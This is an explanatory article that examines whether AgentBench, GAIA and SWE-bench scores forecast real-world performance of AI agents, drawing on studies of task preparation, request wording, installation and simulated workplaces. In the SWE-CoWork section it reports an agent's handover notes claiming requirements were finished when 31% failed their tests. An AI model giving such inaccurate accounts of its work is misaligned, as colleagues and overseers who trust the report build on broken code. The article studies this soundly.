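# Do AgentBench, GAIA and SWE-bench scores predict how AI agents perform in real use?

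## AgentBench, GAIA and SWE-bench, and what their scores are taken to show

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command. People use agents to fix software, search the web, query databases and shop online. Researchers compare agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Three of the best known are AgentBench, GAIA and SWE-bench, all from 2023.

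An agent that scores 80% on one of these benchmarks has usually completed 80% of the tasks, and it is natural to expect it to complete about 80% of similar jobs at work. Critics say the score partly measures skill at handling the test itself, while defenders say it reflects a capability that carries over to other work.

An agent's benchmark score depends on the model, scaffold, environment, evaluation harness and grader together, though people usually quote it under the model's name alone. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns the model into an agent. The environment is everything the agent can observe and change during a task, including files, installed software, websites and databases. The evaluation harness is the program that starts the environment, runs the agent and applies the grader. The grader is the rule or program that decides whether a result counts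 as a success. For an agent that repairs a bug, the environment is a copy of the faulty code on a machine with the right software installed. The scaffold supplies an instruction and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The harness prepares the copy, lets the agent work until it stops or reaches a set limit, and then runs the grader, which is a set of automatic tests.

### AgentBench

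In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments. They built five of the environments and adapted the other three, which cover household, shopping and browsing tasks, from earlier datasets. The table lists all eight with the results of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

| Environment | What the agent does | Measure | Test problems | Average of 27 models | GPT-4 |
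|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions about a Linux machine, or changes it, by typed commands | Success rate | 144 | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Database | Queries and edits tables in the language SQL | Success rate | 300 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a vast store of linked facts | F1 (penalises wrong and missing answers) | 150 | 13.9 | 58.8 |
| Card game | Commands a team of fish against a simple program | Reward, based on wins | 20 | 12.0 | 74.5 |
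| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a hidden story through yes-or-no questions | Share of plot points found | 50 | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| Household | Moves objects around a house described in text | Success rate | 50 | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | Finds a suitable product in a simulated shop | Reward | 200 | 30.7 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | Chooses clicks, selections and typing on web pages | Success rate per step | 177 | 11.6 | 29.0 |

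Liu and colleagues treat each evaluation as a partially observable Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, U, O). S is the set of environment states, A is the set of actions open to the agent, and T is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. R assigns the reward, U is the set of task instructions, and O is the set of observations the agent can receive. The process is partially observable because the agent receives only an observation, such as the output of its last command, and never the full state. It chooses its next action from that observation and the history of the exchange.

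One of AgentBench's operating-system questions is how many users of a machine have home directories outside the usual folder. The harness starts a fresh copy of Ubuntu Linux in a container, an isolated and disposable software environment. The model receives the instructions and replies with a "thought" and an "action" in a single turn. A sensible first action would be a command that prints the file listing all user accounts. The container runs the command, the harness returns the output, and the model replies again. Problems in this environment take about eight turns on average. When the model submits a number, the grader compares it with the stored answer and records a success or a failure.

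A run can also end early because the conversation exceeds the length the model can process, the reply breaks the required format, the action is not allowed, or the agent runs out of turns. These endings were common in 2023, when 53.3% of database runs across the models ended on a format error and 64.1% of household runs ended on an action outside the permitted list. Liu and colleagues note that the database format check was strict and gave no second try. A low database score could therefore come from formatting errors or poor SQL.

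The overall score needs some care, because it is not a percentage of anything. For each environment, the harness divides the model's score by the average score of the 27 original models, and then it averages the eight results:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (model's score in environment *i* ÷ average score in environment *i*)

For GPT-4, the operating-system term is 42.4 ÷ 10.8, or about 3.9, and the shopping term is 61.1 ÷ 30.7, or about 2.0. The mean of all eight terms is 4.01, so GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model of mid-2023. The weighting stops the easy shopping task from outweighing the others, but it also means that the card game and the household tasks, which make up only 70 of the 1,091 test problems, supply about 38% of GPT-4's total.

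Liu and colleagues take GPT-4's 78% in the household environment as a sign of its practical usability "in this scenario", but elsewhere they judge that even GPT-4 does not qualify as a practically usable agent. GPT-4 solved 39 of 50 problems in a text game, where putting a pan on the dining table means choosing the right sentence from a list, so the score is very weak evidence of how well it would control a household robot.

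In October 2025 AgentBench's maintainers, a Tsinghua University group called THUDM, released a function-calling version, in which the model returns a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. According to the repository, THUDM's *AgentBench*, this version runs five tasks fully in containers: household, database, knowledge graph, operating system and shopping. It leaves out the card game, the puzzles and web browsing, and it reports ordinary percentages, so its scores aren't comparable with the 4.01 of 2023.

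The top five entries on Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard*, a third-party tracker last updated in April 2026, are open models that Tsinghua researchers trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in AgentBench's own environments. The largest has 32 billion parameters and scores 70.4%. The smallest has 3 billion and scores 60.0%, just ahead of Anthropic's far more general Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58.9%. None of the leading models of 2026 appears in the top ten. AgentBench is still useful for research on training agents, but it no longer helps much in choosing which frontier model to deploy.

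### GAIA

Three months after AgentBench, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, objected to its design in *GAIA*. They argued that testing in closed environments risks measuring how well an assistant has learned particular software interfaces instead of how well it copes with the real world. Their benchmark consists of 466 questions that a person would find simple but tedious. It prescribes no tools, so the agent may find the answer in any way, on the open web or in an attached file.

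GAIA's questions fall into three levels, based on how many steps and tools their human writers needed to answer them. Level 1 takes at most about five steps and one tool, and Level 2 roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 has no limit on either. People typically spend 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex.

One GAIA question comes with an Excel file of sales at a fast-food chain and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks, in dollars with two decimal places. GPT-4, using a tool for running code, wrote a few lines of Python that loaded the file and added up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream. Every model gets the same instruction to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. GPT-4 answered $89706.00. The grader ignores harmless differences in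 format when it compares an answer with the stored one, and it found that GPT-4's answer matched.

A Level 3 question has the same form but takes many more steps to answer. Starting from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, the agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. The answer is that member's surname and minutes in space, "White; 5876".

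GAIA grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns full credit and a search that is flawless except for one misread digit earns none. Mialon and colleagues accepted this because it made grading easy and objective, but writing the questions took considerable work. Two further annotators answered each question independently. Only 68% of the questions passed as first written, and the team corrected or dropped the rest. They estimated that each question took about two hours of work. The team published 166 questions with their answers and withheld the answers to the other 300, which serve as the test set for a public leaderboard.

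When GAIA launched, the main reported result was that people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The 92% is the estimated success rate of the annotators who checked the questions. For the 15%, the researchers chose plugins by hand to suit each question, so they call it an "oracle" estimate. GPT-4 would probably have done worse if it had to find its own tools. Even with this help, it scored no higher than 30% on Level 1 and solved no Level 3 questions.

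Mialon and colleagues also acknowledged what their questions leave out. The agent only has to click and read on websites, never upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. Each question must have exactly one answer, so the wording is unnaturally precise. A real user would ask something vaguer and expect the assistant to handle it. All the questions are in English and rely on English web pages.

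By mid-2026 the launch gap had closed. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, the official ranking on the withheld answers, has an entry of 3 June 2026 at 93.36%, with 97.85% on Level 1, 91.82% on Level 2 and 87.76% on Level 3. That is slightly above the human figure of 92%. The entry is a system from CustomGPT.ai that combines four models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the leaderboard shows only the best run of each submission. (Hugging Face has closed the companion board for the public questions.)

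Researchers at Princeton University ran GAIA under more uniform conditions. Their paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), describes 23 evaluations on 165 of the public questions, with 14 models and two scaffolds. On their results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4 scores highest at 64.85%, and GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting scores 62.80%. These scores and the 93.36% come from different questions, different dates and very different amounts of engineering, so the gap between them has no single cause. GPT-5 is in both sets of results, so it has no single GAIA score.

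### SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can accept (merge) or send back. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

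The agent receives the text of the issue, averaging 195 words, and the project's code as it stood before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It has to produce a patch, a file specifying which lines to change. The human-written fix, called the gold patch, edits about 33 lines on average. The harness applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent's patch has broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

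A failed attempt from the original paper shows how strict the scoring is. Users of Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, had reported that a section headed "Other Parameters" was formatted wrongly when a certain setting was on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to a model they had trained for the purpose, along with the file that the human developer had edited. The model changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the gold patch checks the setting first. The model fixed the reported problem but scored zero for the task, because it broke the output for anyone who keeps the setting off and so failed a test that covers that case.

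The first published SWE-bench results came from language models that were not working as agents. A keyword search selected some files, and the model wrote its patch in one attempt, without being able to run anything. Claude 2, the best model in the main comparison, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human developer had edited.

Today's results come from models that can explore the code, run it and revise their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one such set-up on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, then receives the output and the amount of budget left. The model has a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches, and it works in a minimal Linux container with no network access. Epoch AI deletes the project's history from after the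 issue because it contains the human solution, and warns the model in the prompt not to modify the tests.

That page is named after SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that has largely replaced the full benchmark. Some of the original tasks were unfair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that they had over-specific tests, vague descriptions or complicated installation requirements. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released the subset in August 2024, after 93 software developers had reviewed the candidate tasks. Three developers checked each task to see whether the issue was clear and the tests were reasonable.

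The selection made the benchmark fairer but narrower. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that annotators estimated 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer who knows the code less than 15 minutes, another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks more than four hours. Nearly half of all tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and five projects account for over 80%.

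Scores on Verified are now close to the maximum. A table in R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's June 2026 models at 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports an average of 96.0% over five trials. But Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are defective, for example because the tests demand something the issue never mentions. If they were right, a model scoring 96% is passing some tests whose requirements it could not have foreseen from the issue text. Their count was deliberately strict, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

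Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and developers are dropping it. OpenAI had already stopped reporting Verified scores when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, which gives results for three other SWE-bench variants but not for Verified. Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on one of them, SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes spread over several files.

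### From a score to a forecast

These benchmarks were meant to be more than puzzles. Jimenez and colleagues say SWE-bench faithfully reflects real coding environments. Mialon and colleagues thought that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably be a competent general AI. Brand and Denain made a more careful claim when scores on SWE-bench Verified still had room to rise. They wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects without help.

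Psychologists who design tests for people have long distinguished construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, from predictive validity, the degree to which its scores predict results in the setting people care about. These claims treat the two as one, but a test can have either without the other. SWE-bench Verified might be a poor measure of "software engineering", because so much of it consists of small repairs to Django, and still rank agents correctly for other programming work because the same abilities matter in both. Or it might measure small Python repairs perfectly but fail to predict how useful an agent would be to a company whose engineers spend their time working out what the customer wants. Reading the tasks and the agents' transcripts can settle much about construct validity, but testing predictive validity requires comparing scores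 with results from actual use.

It also matters what one hopes to predict. Picking the better of two agents requires only that the order carries over. The step from "scores 80%" to "does 80% of such jobs in use" requires the level to carry over as well, which is far more demanding. At least five things would have to be true:

- The environment in use is similar to the one in the test, and so is the mix of jobs. The mix alone can move the result a long way. Suppose, with invented success rates, that an agent completes 85% of jobs that take a person under an hour and 30% of longer ones. About 91% of Verified tasks are of the short kind, so the agent scores 80% there. At a company where half the jobs take longer than an hour, the same agent completes 57.5%, although nothing about it has changed.
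- The scaffold is the same. In the Princeton runs on GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% with one scaffold and 37.0% with the other. A customer who connects that model to a third scaffold cannot rely on either number.
- The grader agrees with the people who will use the result. Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that passing tests is not enough, since code from models was often less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than human code. GAIA's grader accepts a bare answer, whereas someone with money at stake would want to see where it came from.
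- The agent has not met the answers before. The code and the fixes behind SWE-bench were public for years before the benchmark existed. AgentBench and GAIA keep their test answers private, which guards against direct copying but not against every kind of familiarity with the material.
- The skill transfers, meaning that success in the test environment brings success in others. The 3-billion-parameter model that edges out Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentBench is a warning here. Training in an environment can raise the score in that environment a great deal, and the score alone cannot tell anyone how much of the gain would survive elsewhere.

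When one of these conditions fails, the forecast can be too low as well as too high. AgentBench ends a database run at the first formatting error, while a commercial product could ask the model to try again. GAIA marks the answer "5,875 minutes" as wrong, though many users would be happy with it. None of the three benchmarks lets the agent ask the person who set the task what they meant, which is often the quickest way to get a job right.

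## How a prepared environment changes the task

The people who built a benchmark's environment have done part of the job before an agent starts. For a task in SWE-bench Verified, they found a bug report clear enough to act on and identified the one repository where the fix belongs. They restored the code to its state before the human fix and installed the other software it needed at the time.

Installing old software by hand is laborious, and Vergopoulos, Mueller and Vechev (2025) argue in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* that this severely limits how many projects a benchmark like SWE-bench, which covers 12, can include. They wrote an agent to do the work. It recovered a correct historical environment for 20% to 30% of the repositories they tried, and for 55% to 75% of the tasks within those repositories. SWE-bench-Live, a related benchmark, also uses an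 agent. According to *EnvPilot* (2026), that agent picks a base system, installs the dependencies (the other software a project relies on) and checks that the tests run. Projects that neither people nor agents can get running never become benchmark tasks, so the tasks probably lean towards software that is easy to install.

The instructions remove further parts of the job. Under the typical prompt reproduced in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the agent has no user to ask and should settle any ambiguity with reasonable engineering judgement. The final tests run in a fresh environment with frozen dependencies and no network, and changes outside the project's folder don't count.

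| What the builder does | What the agent gets | What someone at work would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the files | The right documents, or the right repository | Search drives, chats and old tickets, and decide which version is current |
| Installs the software | A container in which the project already runs | Find compatible versions, start databases and services, and repair failed installations |
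| Freezes a snapshot | Code and data that nobody else touches | Notice colleagues' changes and check that the work still fits them |
| Writes the request | A complete and precise statement of the task | Find out what the person asking actually wants |

GAIA, AgentBench and SWE-bench prepare their tasks to different degrees. A GAIA agent has to search the open web, but any file attached to the task is the right one. A SWE-bench agent has to find the faulty lines itself, but they are always in the repository it was given. In a company, a fix may need matching changes in several repositories, which *CrossSWE* (2026) tests. Developers may also edit the code while the agent is working. *SWE-Touch* tests that case, and current models largely cannot notice such edits and recheck their own work.

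All this help almost certainly raises scores, but the size of the effect is harder to measure because benchmarks with messier conditions usually have different tasks as well. The most informative studies keep the task fixed and change only the preparation.

### Choosing the files

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, did this for the choice of files. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from records donated by a real company. They removed identifying details and rewrote the material so that no record matches a real product or person. An agent in PharmaCo takes the place of a particular employee on a particular date, and the employee's position and the date determine what it can read and change. Most files are on shared drives, but only employees in certain roles can open personal and confidential ones.

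Hua and Lian built the company before adding any tasks. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, then wrote eight tasks based on real events there. They include an audit of a supplier's change, an assessment of a product's shelf life and a response to an authority. The tasks have 72 criteria in total, and each checks one aspect of whether the finished document is ready for sign-off.

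Every task ran under two conditions. In one, the agent could open everything its employee could see, which meant hundreds of files, including 775 for two of the seats. In the other, it received only the files that one of the experts had picked while writing the task, with a median of nine. The experts could not add, summarise, rename or reorganise anything. The request, the grader, the agent's settings and the computing budget stayed the same. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with the full set of files and twice with each expert's selection, for 192 runs in total.

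Hua and Lian also checked whether the agent had reached the evidence it needed for each criterion. They counted the evidence as reached only if the agent had opened every document in at least one sufficient set, so seeing a file's name in a list did not count.

| | Everything the employee could see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Needed evidence reached | 72.8% | 90.4% |
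| Criteria passed once the agent had the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Tool calls per run | 34.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, criteria passed | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6, criteria passed | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, criteria passed | 59.7% | 66.7% |

Picking the files for the agents raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points. The agents read about half as many files and still found the evidence more often. Once they had it, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the hundreds of irrelevant files seem to have made the right ones harder to find without confusing the agents.

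A short calculation shows how much of the gap comes from finding the evidence. The pass rate splits into two parts:

pass rate = P(evidence found) × P(pass if found) + P(evidence not found) × P(pass if not found)

With the full set of files, agents passed 84.2% of criteria when they had found the evidence and about 23% when they had not. If they had kept those rates but found the evidence 90.4% of the time, as they did with the experts' files, they would have passed about 78.4% of criteria (0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.23). They actually passed 76.9% with the experts' files, before statistical adjustment. The difference in how often agents found the evidence is therefore large enough to account for the whole difference in pass rates.

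This doesn't quite prove that access is the only cause, because the evidence agents found among hundreds of files may belong to the easier criteria, which would inflate the 84.2%. Hua and Lian therefore treat the pass rate after finding evidence as descriptive.

The effect reversed in one task, "validation defense". Agents passed 65.7% of the criteria with the experts' files and 78.7% with everything, although they found the evidence equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to make sense of the evidence. A prepared environment can therefore make a task harder. In another task, the second expert's first selection omitted a document that all 14 criteria depended on. The team caught this before the runs and had the expert add the file, but in a benchmark without such a check, every agent would have appeared incompetent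 at that task.

The three agents ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full set of files and by only 7.7 with the experts' selection. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Opus's lead came from its skill at finding the relevant files, which no longer helps when someone else has found them. This fits Grok's results better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol's gain in access was the largest of the three, at 22.3 points, but its pass rate rose by only 6.9. Each model also ran in a different coding product, so the differences between agents may be partly due to the scaffold.

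When a different expert picked the files, the pass rate on a task changed by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. This figure warrants more caution than the others because it mixes the effect of changing experts with chance variation between runs, and six runs per environment are too few to separate the two. In three of the eight tasks, both experts had picked exactly the same files, so any difference there is due to chance. The largest difference, 13.3 points, occurred in one of those three tasks, the shelf-life assessment.

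The main result is more robust, though it still rests on eight tasks from one company. Its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, and Hua and Lian warn that the interval may be inaccurate with so few tasks. Leaving out any single task gives a difference between 6.4 and 11.8 points, so no single task accounts for the result. But pharmaceutical companies keep unusually long and formal records, and an agent might find things less easily at a firm with worse filing, or more easily at a small one. Subtracting 8.7 points from another benchmark's score would therefore not give a reliable forecast.

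The result applies most directly to benchmarks that give the agent selected documents. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the writer of each task chooses the agent's reference files. SWE-bench makes the agent search a whole repository, so it tests some of the same things as PharmaCo's full set of files. But SWE-bench's repositories are public code, with no roles, permissions or personal drives.

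The relevant pass rate also depends on how people use the agent. The higher rate applies when an employee attaches the nine right documents to a request, because the employee has then done the same work as Hua and Lian's experts. An employee who connects the agent to the shared drive and asks for a finished report should expect a rate nearer the lower one.

### Installing the software

SWE-bench's containers come with everything installed. Without them, an agent would have to get the project running before it could run any tests, which is difficult in itself.

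*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent installing DataHub, a project that combines parts written in Java, Python and JavaScript. At its seventh command, the agent installed version 17 of Node, the program that runs the JavaScript part. The installation succeeded, but that version no longer supports a method that DataHub's web interface depends on. The problem appeared only at the fourteenth command, when the agent tried to start the interface. Undoing the latest command would not have helped, because the mistake was seven commands earlier. Such delayed failures are typical of installation work, because a package manager can confirm that a piece of software has installed correctly, but not that it is the right version or that it will work with everything installed later.

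The first large tests gave poor results. *EnvBench* (2025) covers 994 repositories, and the best of three methods configured 6.69% of the Python ones and 29.47% of those in Java and related languages. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) followed a few months later with 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux system. The agent has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, set up databases and start background services, and a fixed command then checks whether the setup works.

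In these tests, OpenHands, then one of the leading coding agents, succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. Between 38% and 89% of its actions were unnecessary compared with what a skilled person would have done. Some of its installations were also lost when the session ended, so a human colleague could not have continued the agent's work. A benchmark that discards its container after grading would never detect this problem.

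Agents have improved since then. Li and colleagues' agent divides an installation into stages, tests each one, and saves a copy of the system whenever a test succeeds. If a later failure points to an earlier mistake, the agent returns to the copy saved before it. At the end, it repeats the whole procedure on a clean system to catch installations that worked only because of leftovers from a failed attempt. The agent succeeded on 70.4% of the 54 repository tasks in SetupBench, compared with 46.3% for an earlier agent. Both used the same language model, so the gain came from the software around it.

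*FDE-Bench* (September 2026) has 136 tasks in configuring systems for deployment. The best of seven agents solved 75% of them. On average, the agents solved 82.0% of the tasks that started from a broken configuration and 51.3% of those that started from nothing. All seven did worse when starting from nothing. Ten tasks went unsolved by all seven agents, although the reference solutions show that all ten can be solved.

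Current agents can therefore often do this work, but far less reliably than they repair code in SWE-bench's ready-made containers, where scores have reached 96%. The two figures come from different tasks and partly from different models, so they allow only a rough comparison. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes installation as a bottleneck. Its test also includes installation instructions that contain mistakes, as those of real projects often do.

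How much this matters depends on where the agent works. A developer who starts a coding agent on their own computer has usually installed the project already, so SWE-bench's containers imitate that setup fairly well. An agent that starts on an empty cloud machine has to install the project first. If the installation fails, the agent may still write a correct patch, but it can't run the tests to check.

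### Wording the request

The public page for Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) shows two versions of the same job, which is to make Google Books a backup source of information for an online book catalogue. The version from SWE-bench Pro has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. It specifies which functions to write, in which files, and what each must accept and return. The realistic version is a 639-character chat message with no code names.

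The long version is so detailed partly because of how the benchmark grades solutions. Its fixed tests call particular functions by name, so an agent that solves the problem with differently named functions would fail them. A benchmark with shorter requests therefore needs a more flexible grader. Snorkel AI uses a second agent that follows experts' instructions and writes tests to suit each solution.

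The best entry on the Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 24.0%. The tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, and a solution also has to avoid excessive length and follow the project's conventions, so the short requests are not the only reason scores are lower.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording. It took the first request from each of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents in a public collection, and kept the 718 that were programming tasks. It compared these requests with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

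In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and added at most a link, a date or a similar detail. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions gave so little detail. The rest also gave the behaviour the user wanted, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software versions involved, or the reason for wanting a new feature. Most real requests (87%) were casual in tone, while most benchmark descriptions (94%) were formal.

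Kim and colleagues then had a language model sort the content of 381 benchmark task descriptions by type and rewrite each description in the style of a real request. This let them remove one type of information at a time while keeping the code, the tests and the human fix the same. Seven models attempted both the original tasks and a version that matched the real requests in content and style, with three runs for each.

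All seven models did worse on the realistic version, with success rates falling by 4.0 to 8.0 points. The average drop was 6.4 points, about a seventh of what each model had scored before. Success rates fell more on bug fixes, by an average of 9.1 points, than on new features, where they fell by 3.7. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but four of the models had started within 1.7 points of each other, so a small shift was enough to reorder them.

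The cause was missing information. Casual language by itself made no consistent difference, and neither did leaving out the steps for reproducing a bug or the details of the user's system. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores on bug fixes by 8.0 points. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though only one of the four models in that comparison showed a clear effect. A user who writes "this crashes on empty input" hasn't said whether the program should return nothing, show an error or ask again, and SWE-bench's tests may accept only one of these.

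An earlier project, Saving SWE-Bench, also rewrote benchmark issues as the kind of message developers send to a chat assistant, using patterns from real conversations. But Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of the request at once, so a drop in the score could not be traced to any one of them. RealSWE's method avoids this problem.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 6.4 points. Kim and colleagues tested no frontier models, and a stronger model may be better at working out what the user meant, or may start from a higher score and lose more points. The agents also had only one message to work from, whereas in real use a developer who gets the wrong behaviour can say so and the agent can try again.

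Adding conversation may not solve the problem, though. The builder also prepares the simulated user, and that choice affects the score. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests five models as coding agents in longer sessions with a simulated user, and none solved more than 29.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied at 29.3% when the user had a neutral personality. When the user was a nitpicking expert, GPT-5.5 scored 25.3% and Opus 22.7%, and most of the models went through nearly twice as many exchanges.

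### Work that depends on colleagues

Rewriting a request leaves all the information in one place, or at least one repository, but in organisations it is often scattered. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) describes a simple question whose answer could depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. *SlackBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in software projects, where people record decisions in chat channels, shared documents and code changes, and some of these records are out of date or contradict each other.

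*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) attempts to test agents under such conditions. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, covering 11 programming languages. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know different things. It receives a brief handover note and has to find out the rest.

According to Cornelißen (2026), *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the note is about 200 words long, and the requirements are spread over an average of six colleagues. The agent can also consult a project board, documents, chat histories and old code changes. It has eight hours to ask questions, sort out contradictions, write and test the code, and hand over the result. The reference solution adds an average of nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files, compared with about 33 edited lines in SWE-bench.

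| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues an average of zero messages, and so obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Agents that ask too few questions lose a good deal of partial progress, but something else seems to keep them from finishing assignments. In one of the benchmark's own experiments, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements in writing at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but the number of assignments they completed did not change.

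Part of the explanation is that an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, and large assignments give an agent many chances to make a mistake. If an agent had a 79% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it would pass all ten less than 10% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one bug can break many of them, but the example shows how an agent can pass a fairly high share of tests and still complete almost no assignments.

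The rest of the explanation is how the agents worked. An analysis of Claude Opus 5.5's runs found that, on average, 93% of its first questions about a piece of work went to the colleague responsible for it. Yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Cornelißen also reports that 56% of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement failed even though the agent knew the requirement. In 49 runs, it stopped while part of the assignment was still open.

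Opus's handover notes were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests. An employer might find this worse than the low completion rate, because a colleague who trusts the note will build on code that doesn't work. SWE-bench can't detect this kind of error because it tests only the patch, not what the agent says about it.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the simulated colleagues. Real colleagues might volunteer information or check on a new agent that had gone quiet, but they might also be away. Nobody has compared the simulated company with a real one, so the 8%, like the 96% on SWE-bench Verified, is not a forecast of performance in real use.

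Newer results also suggest that some agents can cope with a workplace. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 companies in which an agent works a nine-hour day. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It handles routine duties alongside a project that involves other departments, and new events keep interrupting it. A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

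ORGWorld's scoring is as strict as SWE-CoWork's, so strict scoring and simulated colleagues don't by themselves reduce every model's score to near zero. Unlike ORGWorld, SWE-CoWork requires agents to write thousands of lines of working code, and its published results don't include Fable 5.2. Until someone runs Fable 5.2 on SWE-CoWork, it is unclear how much of the difference in scores comes from the task and how much from the model.

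### The case for preparation

Benchmark builders use a fixed environment so that they can compare agents under the same conditions and other researchers can repeat the test. A real company changes every day. If two agents tried the same job there a week apart, they would face different files and colleagues, and perhaps a different job, so nobody could tell whether the better result came from the better agent.

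Even the studies that criticise preparation depend on it. Hua and Lian rebuilt PharmaCo three times and confirmed that every file came out identical. They kept the date fixed, and nobody in the company changed a file during a run. Without those controls, they could not have attributed the 8.7-point difference to the choice of files. Kim and colleagues likewise needed SWE-bench's containers and tests to show how much a missing sentence lowers scores.

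A prepared environment also lets builders test one skill at a time. When an agent in an untidy environment returns a wrong report, it may have missed a document, misread it, misunderstood the request or written the conclusion badly. If it also fails when given the right documents and a clear request, its builders know that better search won't be enough. SWE-CoWork used this method when it gave agents complete requirements, and the experiment shifted attention from asking questions to finishing the work.

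Realistic tests are also expensive. WorkWorlds took about 110 hours of experts' time and cost roughly $18,000 for eight tasks, not counting pilot runs. At that rate, a benchmark with as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified would cost over a million dollars. Small benchmarks have wide margins of error, as Hua and Lian's own results show, so a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between a realistic test and a precise one.

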